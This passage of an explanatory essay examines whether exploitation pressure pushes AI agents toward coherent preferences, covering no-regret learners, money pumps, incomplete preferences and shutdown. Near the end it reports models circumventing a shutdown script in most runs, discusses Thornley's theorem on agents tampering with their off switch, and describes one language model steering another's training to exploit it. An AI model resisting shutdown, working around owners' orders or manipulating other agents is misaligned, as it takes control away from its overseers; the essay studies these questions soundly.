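If the opponent had to announce a fixed mix of moves and keep to it, it could average no more than 0. If it played Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply would be Middle, and the opponent would lose 2 a round. Playing Bottom half the time or less gives it at most 0 in every column. This maximum of 0 is the opponent's Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by committing to a strategy in advance. Under mild conditions, an opponent can get at least roughly its Stackelberg value from any no-regret learner.

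The opponent can do much better by changing its move halfway through. Suppose they play 1,000 rounds and the opponent begins with 500 rounds of Top. The learner plays Left, the only action that has earned anything. The opponent then switches to Bottom. Five rounds later Left has lost its small lead, and the learner moves to Right, which has a total of 0. Middle would now earn the learner 1 point a round, but its total was −500 after the first half and doesn't get back to 0 until the last round. So the learner stays with Right for 495 rounds, and the opponent collects 990 points, almost 1 per round.

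The learner's total is 0. It has no regret, because no single action played in every round would have earned more. But it would have earned 495 more points if it had played Middle each time it played Right.

To do this, the opponent must know the payoffs, but not exactly which algorithm the learner uses. The same plan works on any learner that almost always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. Deng and colleagues note that several of the most popular no-regret methods do this.

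A seller can profit from such learners too. Suppose a buyer values an item at either $10 or $20, with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. A seller with a fixed price can average at most $10, either by charging $10 and always selling or by charging $20 and selling half the time. Hartline describes a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues, in which the seller manipulates a buyer that uses one of these learning methods and extracts its full surplus. In this example, the seller would average about $15.

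### A stronger condition and its limits

The 495 missed points are a reason to consider a stricter standard, called no swap regret. A learner meets it if, for each action it played, replacing that action with any other every time would have gained it almost nothing per round. It can do this by keeping a separate record for each action it takes. In the example, it would start a new record when it switched to Right, and Middle would immediately look better in that record. Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an opponent can't average more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner. Ordinary no-regret learning is enough if the learner has only two actions, or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, as in rock-paper-scissors.

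"In the long run" can mean a very long time. In one of Hartline's examples, the opponent should average only 0, but the learner gains just a cent by choosing correctly. The opponent can average 50 cents while the learner's swap regret is still only half a cent a round. Private information is also a problem, as it was for the buyer. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) gives a stronger condition, "polytope swap regret", that limits the opponent to the Stackelberg value in games with private information.

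An opponent's limited computing power gives the learner some protection. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that no fast program can find a nearly optimal plan against exponential weights in every game, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves a hardness result by a different method. But an exploiter doesn't need the best plan, or one that works in every game. In the game above, the exploiter only had to switch once, halfway through.

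### One language model shapes another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether a language model could learn to steer another model's training. Two copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model, played 20-round games in which each chose between two moves per round. One copy, an ordinary learner, adjusted its weights after every game to score higher, treating its opponent as part of the environment. The other copy, the "shaper", saw a running tally of the results and adjusted its weights only after five games. Its training therefore rewarded it for how its moves changed the learner, as well as for what they earned immediately.

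The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Early in training, the shaper sharply reduced its cooperation, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating. Later it slowly cooperated even less, until it defected almost all the time while the learner still cooperated. A model trained in the ordinary way with a summary of the current game didn't gain this advantage, so the extra information alone doesn't explain it.

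The regret results help explain these scores. In chicken, the two players drive toward each other, and the one that swerves does worse. The shaper learned to go straight and the learner learned to swerve, which is what a committed opponent can get from any no-regret learner. But in the other two competitive games, a no-regret learner with only two moves to choose from could not have done so badly for long. In the prisoner's dilemma it could have earned at least 1 a round by always defecting. In matching pennies the shaper ended up playing heads and tails about equally often, so always choosing the same side would have earned the learner about 0. The learner evidently lacked even the no-regret property, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee.

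The experiment was small, with one model whose moves were single tokens and players who couldn't talk. Larger models might be harder to steer, or better at steering others. Shaping can also help both sides, as it did in the stag hunt, where the players do best if they both take the riskier option.

These results reveal a problem with the idea that exploitation leads to repair, because an opponent who can predict how an agent learns from its losses can also plan for the repair. A customer might pay the lamp shop promptly for months, until retraining on the sales records makes the shopkeeper generous with credit, and then place one very large order on credit and never pay for it. The owner could prevent this by never retraining the shopkeeper, but then opponents would have a fixed target to study, as KataGo's attackers did.

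### When exploiters grow stronger

Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality both depend on a limit on computing power. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that a stricter limit on the traders produces "dumber" but faster reasoners, and a looser one produces smarter but slower reasoners. An obvious objection is that exploiters' computing power keeps growing, so an agent that is safe from this year's traders may not be safe from next year's. By this reasoning, the standard will keep tightening until only an agent very close to coherent can meet it, and the original argument will eventually be right.

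The usual reply is that defenders can buy the same computers. Theorems by Oesterheld and colleagues partly support this by showing that an agent can cover every hypothesis computable within a given time limit if it uses slightly more time itself. The factor by which it exceeds the limit has to keep growing, but it can grow as slowly as one likes. The same theorems show that an agent can't do this within the limit itself, so a defender needs slightly more computing time than its opponents. They also give no useful bound on how long the agent will take to learn, so a shop could go out of business before its agent has learned enough.

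KataGo's history suggests that knowing what to defend against matters more than matching an attacker's resources. KataGo lost to an attacker trained with a tiny fraction of its computing power, because its own training games had never exposed the flaw that the attacker exploited. But in the later rounds of attack and defense, finding a new attack took far more resources than learning to resist it. This helps a developer who can find the attacks first, as OpenAI tries to do with its browser agent. It is less help to someone whose cheap agent has to bargain with the best model on the market, like the staff whom Haiku represented in Anthropic's experiment.

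Even if the objection is right, stronger exploiters don't make every kind of coherence equally necessary. Giving the traders more computing time forces a logical inductor to recognize more patterns, but its beliefs are still incoherent on every day. A stronger exploiter will find circular preferences more easily, but checking past trades for circles takes the agent hardly any more work than before. Agents that run on the same model may need to share their records, though.

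## Whether agents with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation

Completeness may be the easiest of the four axioms for an agent to do without. An agent with incomplete preferences has gaps, which are pairs of options where it neither prefers one to the other nor is exactly indifferent. Such an agent can pay a trader for something it already had, but its preferences don't force it to. If it can avoid that loss while keeping its gaps, the risk of exploitation gives nobody a reason to fill them, and the agent doesn't have to become an expected-utility maximizer.

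### Gaps and ties

Suppose the owner of the lamp shop has told the shopkeeper to care about profit and about drawing visitors, but hasn't told it how many visitors are worth a dollar. The shopkeeper scores three things it might own:

| Option | Profit | Visitors |
|---|---|---|
| A: the lamp | 6 | 3 |
| A-minus: the lamp, with $1 less in the till | 5 | 3 |
| B: the clock | 3 | 6 |

The agent prefers one option to another only if the first is at least as good on both counts and better on at least one. So it prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them.

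A small bonus shows the difference between a gap and a tie. If the shopkeeper were indifferent between two identical lamps, it would take whichever one came with an extra dollar. But adding a dollar to the lamp doesn't settle the choice between the lamp and the clock, because the clock still draws more visitors. Gustafsson treats this insensitivity to small changes as the mark of a gap. Without it, the distinction would make no practical difference, because an agent with gaps would be no easier to exploit than one with ties.

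According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), many decision theorists accept that a rational agent can have gaps in its preferences, as long as the gaps could be filled without creating a contradiction. The shopkeeper passes this test, because any fixed exchange rate between dollars and visitors would give it a complete and consistent ranking.

### A pump the agent can refuse

A trader offers the shopkeeper the clock for the lamp. The shopkeeper has no preference, so it may accept. The trader then offers the lamp back for the clock and $1. The shopkeeper has no preference here either, so it may accept again. If it does, it owns the same lamp and is a dollar poorer, which is worse by its own standards than never having traded.

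In the cyclic pump, the agent makes each swap because it prefers the item offered, even after paying the fee. Here it could refuse either swap without going against any preference. If it tosses a coin whenever it lacks a preference between two options, it makes both swaps only a quarter of the time. Another quarter of the time it makes the first swap and keeps the clock, so the trader has merely exchanged a clock for a lamp, which the trader may not have wanted to do. Gustafsson calls such a pump "non-forcing" and agrees that it is an implausible way to exploit anyone.

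The shopkeeper needs a better way to decide than tossing a coin, because a patient trader could still make money from it. Out of a hundred offers, the shopkeeper would accept about fifty, and every second swap would cost it a dollar, so it would lose about $25.

### Thornley's rule

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks that writers on AI safety have overstated the mathematical case against agents with incomplete preferences. These writers often refer to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent unlike an expected-utility maximizer is liable to choose strategies that are worse for it than other available strategies. Thornley examined the theorems they usually cite and concluded that none proves this.

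Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links the four axioms to a utility function, but it is not about losses. Dutch book arguments are about losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, connects undominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments could in principle justify the axioms themselves, but their premises are debatable, so they are not proofs.

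*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that Gustafsson argues for completeness first and then uses it in his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity. If his argument for completeness fails, those later arguments don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. The simple argument against circular preferences still applies, since it doesn't assume completeness.

Thornley proposes that, instead of tossing a coin, the agent never choose an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. When the shopkeeper trades the lamp for the clock, it turns down the lamp. The trader then offers the lamp back for the clock plus a dollar. Accepting would leave the shopkeeper with the lamp and a dollar less, which is strictly worse than the lamp it turned down, so it refuses and keeps the clock. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference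 between keeping the clock and taking the lamp at that price.

Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against a preference, given three assumptions: the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which offers are coming, and it can work out what it would do later and take that into account now. Suppose the rule did force the agent to do so. The agent has turned down A and now faces X and Y. The rule forbids X because X is worse than A, so the agent has to take Y, although it prefers X to Y. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A. Everything the agent could still get was therefore worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken A.

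### Gustafsson's argument for filling the gaps

Gustafsson thinks that preference gaps are irrational, and he uses a cleverer money pump to argue for this. His argument starts with the shopkeeper that paid a dollar to get its own lamp back. The shopkeeper acted irrationally overall, so at least one of its two choices must have been irrational. The second choice wasn't irrational, because the free lamp was gone by then and only the remaining options mattered. The shopkeeper had no preference between those options, which were the clock and the lamp for a dollar.

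The mistake must therefore have been the first swap. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent happens to do afterwards, so the first swap was a mistake even if the shopkeeper would have refused the second. A rational agent with gaps in its preferences must not give something up if doing so might lead it to a worse version of the same thing and can't lead it to anything it prefers.

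This caution protects the shopkeeper from the simple pump but exposes it to another. The shopkeeper has the lamp, and the trader makes up to four offers, stopping if the shopkeeper accepts one.

1. Keep the lamp and pay $1.
2. Keep the lamp and pay $2.
3. Swap the lamp for the clock.
4. Swap the lamp for the clock and pay $1.

If the shopkeeper refuses all four offers, it keeps the lamp for nothing. But a cautious agent would reason backward from the last offer. At the fourth offer it has no preference, so it might pay $1 for the clock. At the third it can have the clock free, and refusing risks paying for the clock without any chance of getting something it prefers, so it takes the clock. At the second it is choosing between the lamp for $2 and the free clock it would take next, and again it might do either. At the first, refusing risks paying $2 for the lamp and can't lead to anything it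 prefers to the lamp for $1, so it pays the $1. This time its preferences and its caution leave it no other choice, and Gustafsson shows how to repeat the scheme until the payment is large.

Thornley's rule also defeats this pump. A shopkeeper that reaches the fourth offer has already turned down the free clock, so it won't pay a dollar for the same clock. Knowing this, it can safely refuse the earlier offers, and it ends with either the lamp or the clock without paying anything.

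Gustafsson considers a very similar rule, which he calls the Conservative Approach, under which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. He accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to follow this rule, but he sees no reason why it would. In his view, the free clock is no longer available when the fourth offer comes, so its earlier availability is no reason against paying for a clock now.

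That objection is fair if the rule is meant as a principle of rationality, but weak if it is meant as a design for an AI agent. The developer only needs the shopkeeper to respect its earlier refusals reliably and to be able to predict that it will, whether or not rationality requires it to. Such an agent doesn't lose money this way, so its owner has no loss to fix, even if the agent could reasonably have changed its mind.

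Gustafsson argues that to have complete preferences, an agent only needs a method for ranking options when it compares them, just as a calculator needs a method for adding numbers and not a stored list of sums. He is replying to the objection that completeness demands too much of any real mind, since nobody can rank every possible pair of options. Such a method could still be too slow to use, because exact expected-utility maximization is often computationally intractable.

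### What Petersen proved

The fullest defense of agents with gaps in their preferences is Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), which distinguishes two properties an owner might want. An agent is "unexploitable" if no series of offers can force it into a sure loss. It is "opportunistic" if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. The coin-tossing shopkeeper is unexploitable, since nothing forces it to make the swaps, but it isn't opportunistic.

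Petersen builds on Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rational preferences don't have to be complete, or even transitive. They need only satisfy a weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, which forbids any circle of options in which the agent likes each at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. Under Bradley's choice rule, the agent first crosses out every option it likes strictly less than another. Then it crosses out any option it considers exactly as good as one already crossed out, and it may take whatever remains.

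Petersen applies this test to whole plans, which specify what the agent will do in every eventuality, and adds a tie-breaker. Among the plans that pass the test now, the agent must choose one that wasn't strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. He calls the combined rule Dynamic Strong Maximality. When the trader offers the lamp back for a dollar, both accepting and refusing pass Bradley's test. But the plan of swapping the lamp and then buying it back was worse from the start than keeping it, so the shopkeeper refuses.

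What he can prove depends on how much the agent foresees:

- An agent that considers only the offer in front of it can't be forced into a sure loss, as long as it meets Bradley's condition and knows what each option would bring. It could still drift into one.
- An agent that knows all the coming offers, and uses the full rule, never ends with something worse than it could have had.
- An agent that doesn't know which offers will come, but can give each possibility a probability, gets the same protection. If it simply makes a fresh plan at each step, the proof requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. If it works backward from predictions of its own later choices, it doesn't need that condition, so the result covers even a trader who predicts the agent's choices and adjusts the offers.

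The tie-breaker matters here. Petersen shows that an agent working backward with Bradley's original rule can still miss out.

The theorems assume that the agent's preferences stay the same and that it can recall, or has recorded, what was available before. They place no limit on the size of the problem, but the agent has to think it through, and thirty yes-or-no offers in a row allow more than a billion sequences of answers. A careful expected-utility maximizer would face the same difficulty, so it is not specific to incomplete preferences, but in both cases the guarantee applies to an idealized agent.

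### Deals among the agent's parts

An agent can avoid every loss and still miss gains. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that this happens to agents with incomplete preferences, and that they can capture the gains by filling the gaps in their preferences. Wentworth had taken the opposite view four years earlier.

Their example is a pair of friends choosing a pizza together, with scores for each topping:

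| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John and David accept an exchange only if both like it, so as a pair they have incomplete preferences. They prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of those. John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni. But the two exchanges together would take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which both want, so they sign a contract in which each gives up his veto.

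The contract may need some randomness to be fair. Suppose that over a hundred evenings John and David have mushroom on 20 and are offered anchovy, and have anchovy on 80 and are offered pepperoni. With both vetoes in force, John's scores add up to 120 and David's to 260. If both give up their vetoes, John gets 260 but David only 220, so David won't sign. If instead John always waives his veto and David waives his at random one time in four, the 20 mushroom evenings become anchovy evenings and 20 of the 80 anchovy evenings become pepperoni evenings. They then have anchovy 80 times and pepperoni 20 times, which gives John 140 and David 280, so both are better off than with the vetoes in force.

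Wentworth and Lorell claim that a similar deal is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. The lamp, the lamp with a dollar less, and the clock fit this pattern. The two friends can stand for competing considerations inside one agent, such as profit and visitors. An agent with such missing preferences therefore has a reason to commit to filling them in, and it runs out of such deals only when its choices fit a single utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any strategy with no better alternative maximizes utility. They call the argument an intuitive sketch rather than a rigorous proof, and warn that it assumes both parties expect the same offers.

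Thornley answered in a comment on the post that the trouble comes from the vetoes, which are only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. He proposed another, the Caprice Rule, under which an agent rejects a series of trades if some other available series gives a result that is at least as good in every respect and better in one, and chooses freely among the rest. If the friends have mushroom and can see that accepting anchovy now will lead to pepperoni later, the rule requires them to accept the anchovy, so they get the gain without a contract.

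These agents do have to foresee the later offer. Thornley argued that, either way, the agent has no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. If it foresees the pepperoni, it already gets it by following the Caprice Rule, and if it doesn't, it never learns that it missed anything.

Wentworth replied that an agent can think ahead without knowing which trades it will get, and that small decision trees with known offers are a poor model of the world. Thornley answered by treating the unknown offers as a gamble. If accepting anchovy gives an even chance of being offered pepperoni later, the agent can compare that gamble with keeping the mushroom. Over the hundred evenings, an agent that knew the odds and applied the rule to its whole policy would reject vetoing everything, because the contract's policy is better on both scores.

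Thornley acknowledges that the dilemma leaves out the developer, who may notice what the agent misses. Wentworth and Lorell say that their argument suits cases where an agent trades without looking ahead, but a designer or training process took the future into account in choosing its preferences. Thornley accepts that such a designer might complete the agent's preferences, and that ordinary training might make this hard to prevent. But he points out that a designer could choose to keep them incomplete, for instance because that might help with shutdown.

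### Acting as if the gaps were filled

An agent that follows Thornley's rule may behave as if it had filled the gaps in its preferences. Having given up the lamp for the clock, it reliably refuses to pay a dollar to swap back, just as it would if it preferred the clock. It still has no preference between the two and is acting on its memory of the earlier trade, but an observer would see what looks like a preference. The more choices the agent makes, the more such preferences it will seem to have. Gustafsson makes a related point about agents that actually change their preferences to escape a money pump: "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments".

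A mathematical result supports this objection more strongly than the lamp example does. If an agent can randomize its choices, and no available plan beats its own on both scores, then some fixed weighting of the scores makes its plan the best one. In the pizza example, adding John's score for each topping to twice David's gives 4 for mushroom and 7 each for anchovy and pepperoni. An agent maximizing this total would always exchange mushroom for anchovy and wouldn't mind how often it exchanged anchovy for pepperoni, so it might act just as the friends' contract specifies. Once an agent with incomplete preferences has picked a plan that no other beats on both scores, an observer can therefore describe the whole plan as expected-utility maximization.

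Petersen replies that such a description fits what the agent did but fails to predict what it will do. When the shopkeeper can choose the lamp, the lamp with $1, or the clock, it may take the lamp with $1 or the clock, but never the plain lamp. The natural way to describe this with a complete ranking is to call the lamp with $1 and the clock equally good. If it can then choose the lamp with $1, the clock, or the clock with $1, it must take the clock with $1 on that ranking. But it might still take the lamp with $1, because its preferences had a gap all along, and choosing a plan on one occasion didn't close it.

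He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up. That doesn't mean the mule prefers hay or would have minded going the other way.

Wentworth objected, in a comment on Petersen's post, that this only makes the agent fill the gaps in its preferences at the start instead of later. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had the complete preferences that go with it. He argued that this later behavior is what counts for someone who wants an agent to behave differently from a maximizer. Petersen answered that several plans were still acceptable to the agent when it chose, and it didn't mind which it got.

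They are partly talking about different moments, but Wentworth's point matters more as plans get longer. If the shopkeeper makes a new plan each morning, it may pick differently each day, and the mule comparison seems right. But if it makes one plan for its whole working life, it may look just like a maximizer to an observer after the first minute.

Thornley adds that a preference involves more than reliable choice. An agent that prefers the clock would also take opportunities to make getting it more likely, and the rule doesn't require the shopkeeper to do that. But an agent that doesn't care about probabilities can lose money on gambles. Suppose the trader offers a ticket for the lamp, with a 90 percent chance of returning the lamp less a dollar and a 10 percent chance of the clock. The ticket scores 4.8 for profit and 3.3 for visitors, so it isn't worse than the lamp on both counts. If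 the trader will also exchange the lamp for the clock directly, the shopkeeper could instead roll a ten-sided die and make that exchange only on a 1. That scores 5.7 for profit and 3.3 for visitors, saving the shopkeeper an average of 90 cents compared with the ticket.

To avoid the ticket, the shopkeeper has to compare gambles as well as goods. Even an agent with incomplete preferences should presumably prefer one gamble to another if the only difference is that it offers a better prize at the same odds. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) examine a principle of this kind in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. It rules out the ticket without determining how the shopkeeper should rank the lamp against the clock.

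### Whether the gaps close over time

Unforeseen offers can limit an agent's choices even on Petersen's account. Suppose the shopkeeper swaps the lamp for the clock without expecting any further offer, and the trader then offers to swap back for a dollar. Under the rule, the shopkeeper must keep the clock, although it has no preference between the two options. Petersen uses the term "trammelling" for this effect, where past choices force a choice that would otherwise be free.

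He proves that it doesn't happen if the later offers contain no new options, however surprising their order, so the shopkeeper can still end up with anything that was acceptable at the beginning. He also proves that when new options do appear, an agent can still choose freely among options if it has no preference between them and nothing else is strictly better than any of them. The plain lamp and the clock meet this condition, but the lamp with a dollar less does not, because the plain lamp is better.

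A further theorem sets a minimum number of options that must stay open to the agent's free choice. If all the options are sorted into classes, so that the agent can compare any two in the same class and no two in different classes, at least as many options stay open as there are classes. If lamps and clocks formed two such classes, the shopkeeper would always remain free to choose between the best lamp and the best clock.

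But the shopkeeper's options don't sort into classes like that. Taking $4 from the till along with the lamp lowers the lamp's profit score to 2, so the clock now beats it on both counts. The agent can compare this worse lamp option with both the clock and the original lamp, but it still can't compare those two with each other. Money probably creates comparisons like these for most trading agents, at least when the sums are large, so the counting theorem applies to fewer of them than one would hope. The earlier result, about options that nothing else beats, doesn't need the classes. All these results assume that no chance events occur along the way. Petersen left the combination of unforeseen offers and chance events for later work.

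Thornley concedes that an agent following his rule could eventually fill all the gaps in its preferences if it faced a wide enough range of choices, though he thinks this might take a very long time or never happen. He also admits that an agent with gaps has no objection to someone filling them, since the completed preferences would never lead it to do anything it currently disprefers. Further training may therefore remove the gaps even if trading does not.

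### Forgetful agents, copies and surprises

Thornley's rule requires a memory, which many AI agents lack. A shopkeeper that starts each conversation afresh doesn't know that it turned down the lamp an hour ago, so the trader can lead it through the same cycle of trades again. A ledger would solve this. The agent could also follow a simpler rule that needs no memory and swap what it has only for something it strictly prefers. If its strict preferences are transitive, it then prefers each new item to everything it held before, so it can never end up with a worse version of what it started with.

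Like the two friends' vetoes, this habit can make an agent miss gains. The shopkeeper will refuse to trade the lamp for the clock, even if the next customer would have given it the lamp and a dollar for the clock. A forgetful agent with a complete ranking avoids the pump and has a better chance of making that gain. If it values the clock at 50 cents more than the lamp, it takes the clock and then trades it for the lamp and the dollar, without needing a record of either trade. Completing its preferences therefore gives a forgetful agent some of the benefits of a memory, so the case for coherence is stronger for forgetful agents than for Petersen's ideal planner.

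Copies of one agent raise a similar difficulty, even if each remembers everything it has done. Suppose an owner runs a thousand copies of the shopkeeper, half holding lamps and half holding clocks. A trader offers to swap each lamp for a clock at no charge, and each clock for a lamp at a charge of $1. If every copy tosses a coin to decide, about 250 lamps become clocks and about 250 clocks become lamps. The owner has roughly the same stock and is about $250 poorer. No copy has broken Thornley's rule, because none accepted anything worse than what it had itself turned down.

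The trader can't do this to the same copies indefinitely, because a copy that gave up a lamp for a clock won't pay to get a lamp back, and one that refused a clock won't pay for one later. But an owner who keeps launching new copies gives the trader new copies to exploit. The copies could avoid the loss by sharing their records and applying the rule to the whole stock. They could also avoid it by keeping what they have, but then they would miss the opposite deal, in which one customer swaps a clock for a lamp and another pays a dollar to swap back. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is strongest here, because a common exchange rate between lamps and clocks would let every copy accept its half of that deal without consulting the others.

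Agents with complete preferences can also miss gains when they don't foresee an offer. Say the shopkeeper keeps the lamp, then learns that it could have taken the clock and exchanged it for the lamp and a dollar. An agent with complete preferences that ranked the lamp above the clock would have missed the same gain. Petersen argues that such mistakes come from what the agent didn't know, and that completeness wouldn't prevent them.

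Thornley's rule, read literally, can also fail when something unexpected happens. Suppose the shopkeeper swaps the lamp for the clock, the clock falls off the shelf and smashes, and the trader offers a scratched lamp for the pieces. Both the scratched lamp and the pieces are worse than the lamp the shopkeeper turned down, so the rule forbids both. The shopkeeper should take the better of the two, so the rule needs an exception for cases where it forbids every remaining option.

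A different kind of surprise can cost some agents with intransitive preferences money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. It picks C over A, pays a penny to trade C for B, and pays another to trade B for A. It ends up with A, which it could have picked at the start, and is two pennies poorer. It would have picked A if it had foreseen the trades. Without that foresight, it could refuse B only by acting against its preference for B over C. In an online discussion of this example, Thornley said he had become less convinced that it was reasonable to assume advanced AI agents know their offers in advance, and that they might therefore have reason to become transitive. The shopkeeper with two scores already has transitive preferences, which could become intransitive only if its scores stopped determining them.

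Critics of Thornley argue that an agent does badly when it passes up free money, not only when a trader takes money from it. By that standard, a forgetful shopkeeper, or a fleet of copies that don't talk to each other, has a reason to complete its preferences. That reason comes from the search for better results rather than from the threat of swindlers, who can't take anything from an agent that simply keeps what it has. The loss that would prompt a repair is missed profit, which doesn't appear in the accounts. A developer who trains the agent on total profit may detect it by comparing thousands of runs, but an owner with a single shop probably won't.

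## What follows for an agent's willingness to be corrected

The last step of the argument is that agents become less deferential as they become more coherent. If that step is wrong, it matters much less for safety whether swindlers or engineers ever make AI agents coherent. If even roughly coherent agents resist correction, they may do so without ever having lost money to a money pump.

### Obedience as a utility function

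Katja Grace wrote her defense of coherence arguments in reply to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Like Bales after him, Shah had pointed out that any behavior maximizes some utility function if the function can score whole histories and not just end results. Grace illustrates this with a creature that lies on the ground twitching. If a utility function assigns 1 to whatever the creature actually does in each situation and 0 to anything else, the creature maximizes that function perfectly.

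The same construction works for deference. A utility function can assign 1 to every history in which the lamp shop's agent does exactly what a deferential shopkeeper would do, and 0 to the rest. An agent that maximizes this function satisfies all four axioms and stops when its owner says stop, so coherence alone doesn't rule out deference. Soares and colleagues wanted a function that a programmer could write down without already knowing the right action in every situation, so this one doesn't solve their problem.

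Grace accepts the logic but thinks it misses the point, because making sense of an agent's behavior doesn't show that the agent is internally coherent. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One is enjoying the evening, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. An agent with conflicting preferences will likewise tend to change, even if a utility function fits its behavior so far.

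She also guesses that an agent which has valued a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will more likely settle on twelve than start wanting some elaborate sequence of colors. It will then waste less, and so push harder toward whatever it already wanted. Grace concludes that the pressure toward coherence is probably also a pressure toward pursuing goals, and therefore "at least weakly toward risk". Another reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, also calls his argument technically sound but says it overlooks a connection between coherence and goals.

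If her guess is right and agents stay close to where they started, a shopkeeper that cared about both profit and its owner's instructions should still care about both after the repair. But it will now weigh them on one scale, so unless it values obedience above all the profit it could ever make, it will disobey for some amount of money.

Who repairs the agent also matters. In one of Grace's examples, an AI buyer pays $15 for a red ball because it is Tuesday, although its owner would refuse to pay $13. The buyer may be coherent, but the owner still has a reason to change it. An owner's repairs push an agent toward what the owner wants, and most owners want an agent that stops when they tell it to.

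### When an agent interferes with its off switch

Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about when an agent will tamper with its own shutdown button, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out and criticizes. The agent has three options. If it leaves the button alone, somebody will press it with a probability of, say, 50 percent. It can try to prevent that, which lowers the probability to 10 percent, or try to bring it about, which raises it to 90. Thornley makes six assumptions:

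1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. Its preferences are transitive.
3. It likes a higher chance of the better of two prospects at least as much as a lower one.
4. It doesn't mind when probability moves between prospects it is indifferent between.
5. It predicts what it would choose later and takes that into account now.
6. It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

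Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and to cause the press if it prefers what it expects afterward. Tampering does not itself make the outcome worse for the agent, so preventing the press, causing it and leaving the button alone differ only in how likely they make the press. The agent picks whichever option makes its preferred result most likely.

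These assumptions require much less than full coherence. They leave out completeness and continuity, and include only a weak form of independence. A perfectly coherent agent could object to tampering as such, so the sixth assumption isn't a consistency requirement. Making an agent more coherent therefore weakens its deference only if the change also does something else, such as giving the agent a preference about the button, removing an objection to tampering, or teaching it to look far enough ahead to foresee the button being pressed. Foresight complicates this, because it also helps agents with gaps in their preferences avoid money pumps.

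Thornley also argues that useful agents will often have a preference about the button. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, summarize the two results together by saying that an agent discriminating enough to do its job well will usually care whether it keeps running. This second result does depend on completeness. If the shopkeeper can rank every pair of futures, it can be neutral between stopping on Friday and stopping on Saturday only when the two are exactly equally good, so one extra sale on Saturday would make it prefer Saturday.

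Developers could try to make agents object to tampering, but Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, doubts that they can do it reliably. Training would have to distinguish agents that resist shutdown by manipulating their users from agents that merely delay it by satisfying them, and that distinction depends on what people want.

Thorstad thinks this is too gloomy. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up but drops it when asked. The theorem covers what an agent prefers before anyone has made a request. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing may end badly, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will consider ignoring the request worse than honoring it. He argues that the theorem leads to catastrophe only if one also assumes that the agent is badly confused about human wishes or largely unconcerned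 with them.

He is right about catastrophes, but owners need deference in much smaller matters too. An AI shopkeeper that would stop at once to save lives might still work around an order to close early if it thought the order was a commercial mistake.

Experiments on shutdown give the coherence argument little support. Thorstad describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models math problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 percent for o3, zero for GPT-5 and 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. In both cases, clearer instructions reduced the resistance without anyone exploiting the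 models or repairing their preferences.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose swindlers do take money from AI agents, and the fixes developers make in response leave the agents coherent in general. Whether deference survives then depends on how the developers made those fixes. Removing circular preferences by training an agent on long-run profit also teaches it to plan ahead and to prefer running to being stopped, whereas merely getting it to rank lamps, radios and clocks consistently teaches it neither. Deference is in more danger here than in the other outcomes, but because of the agent's goals and planning, which the coherence axioms don't require.

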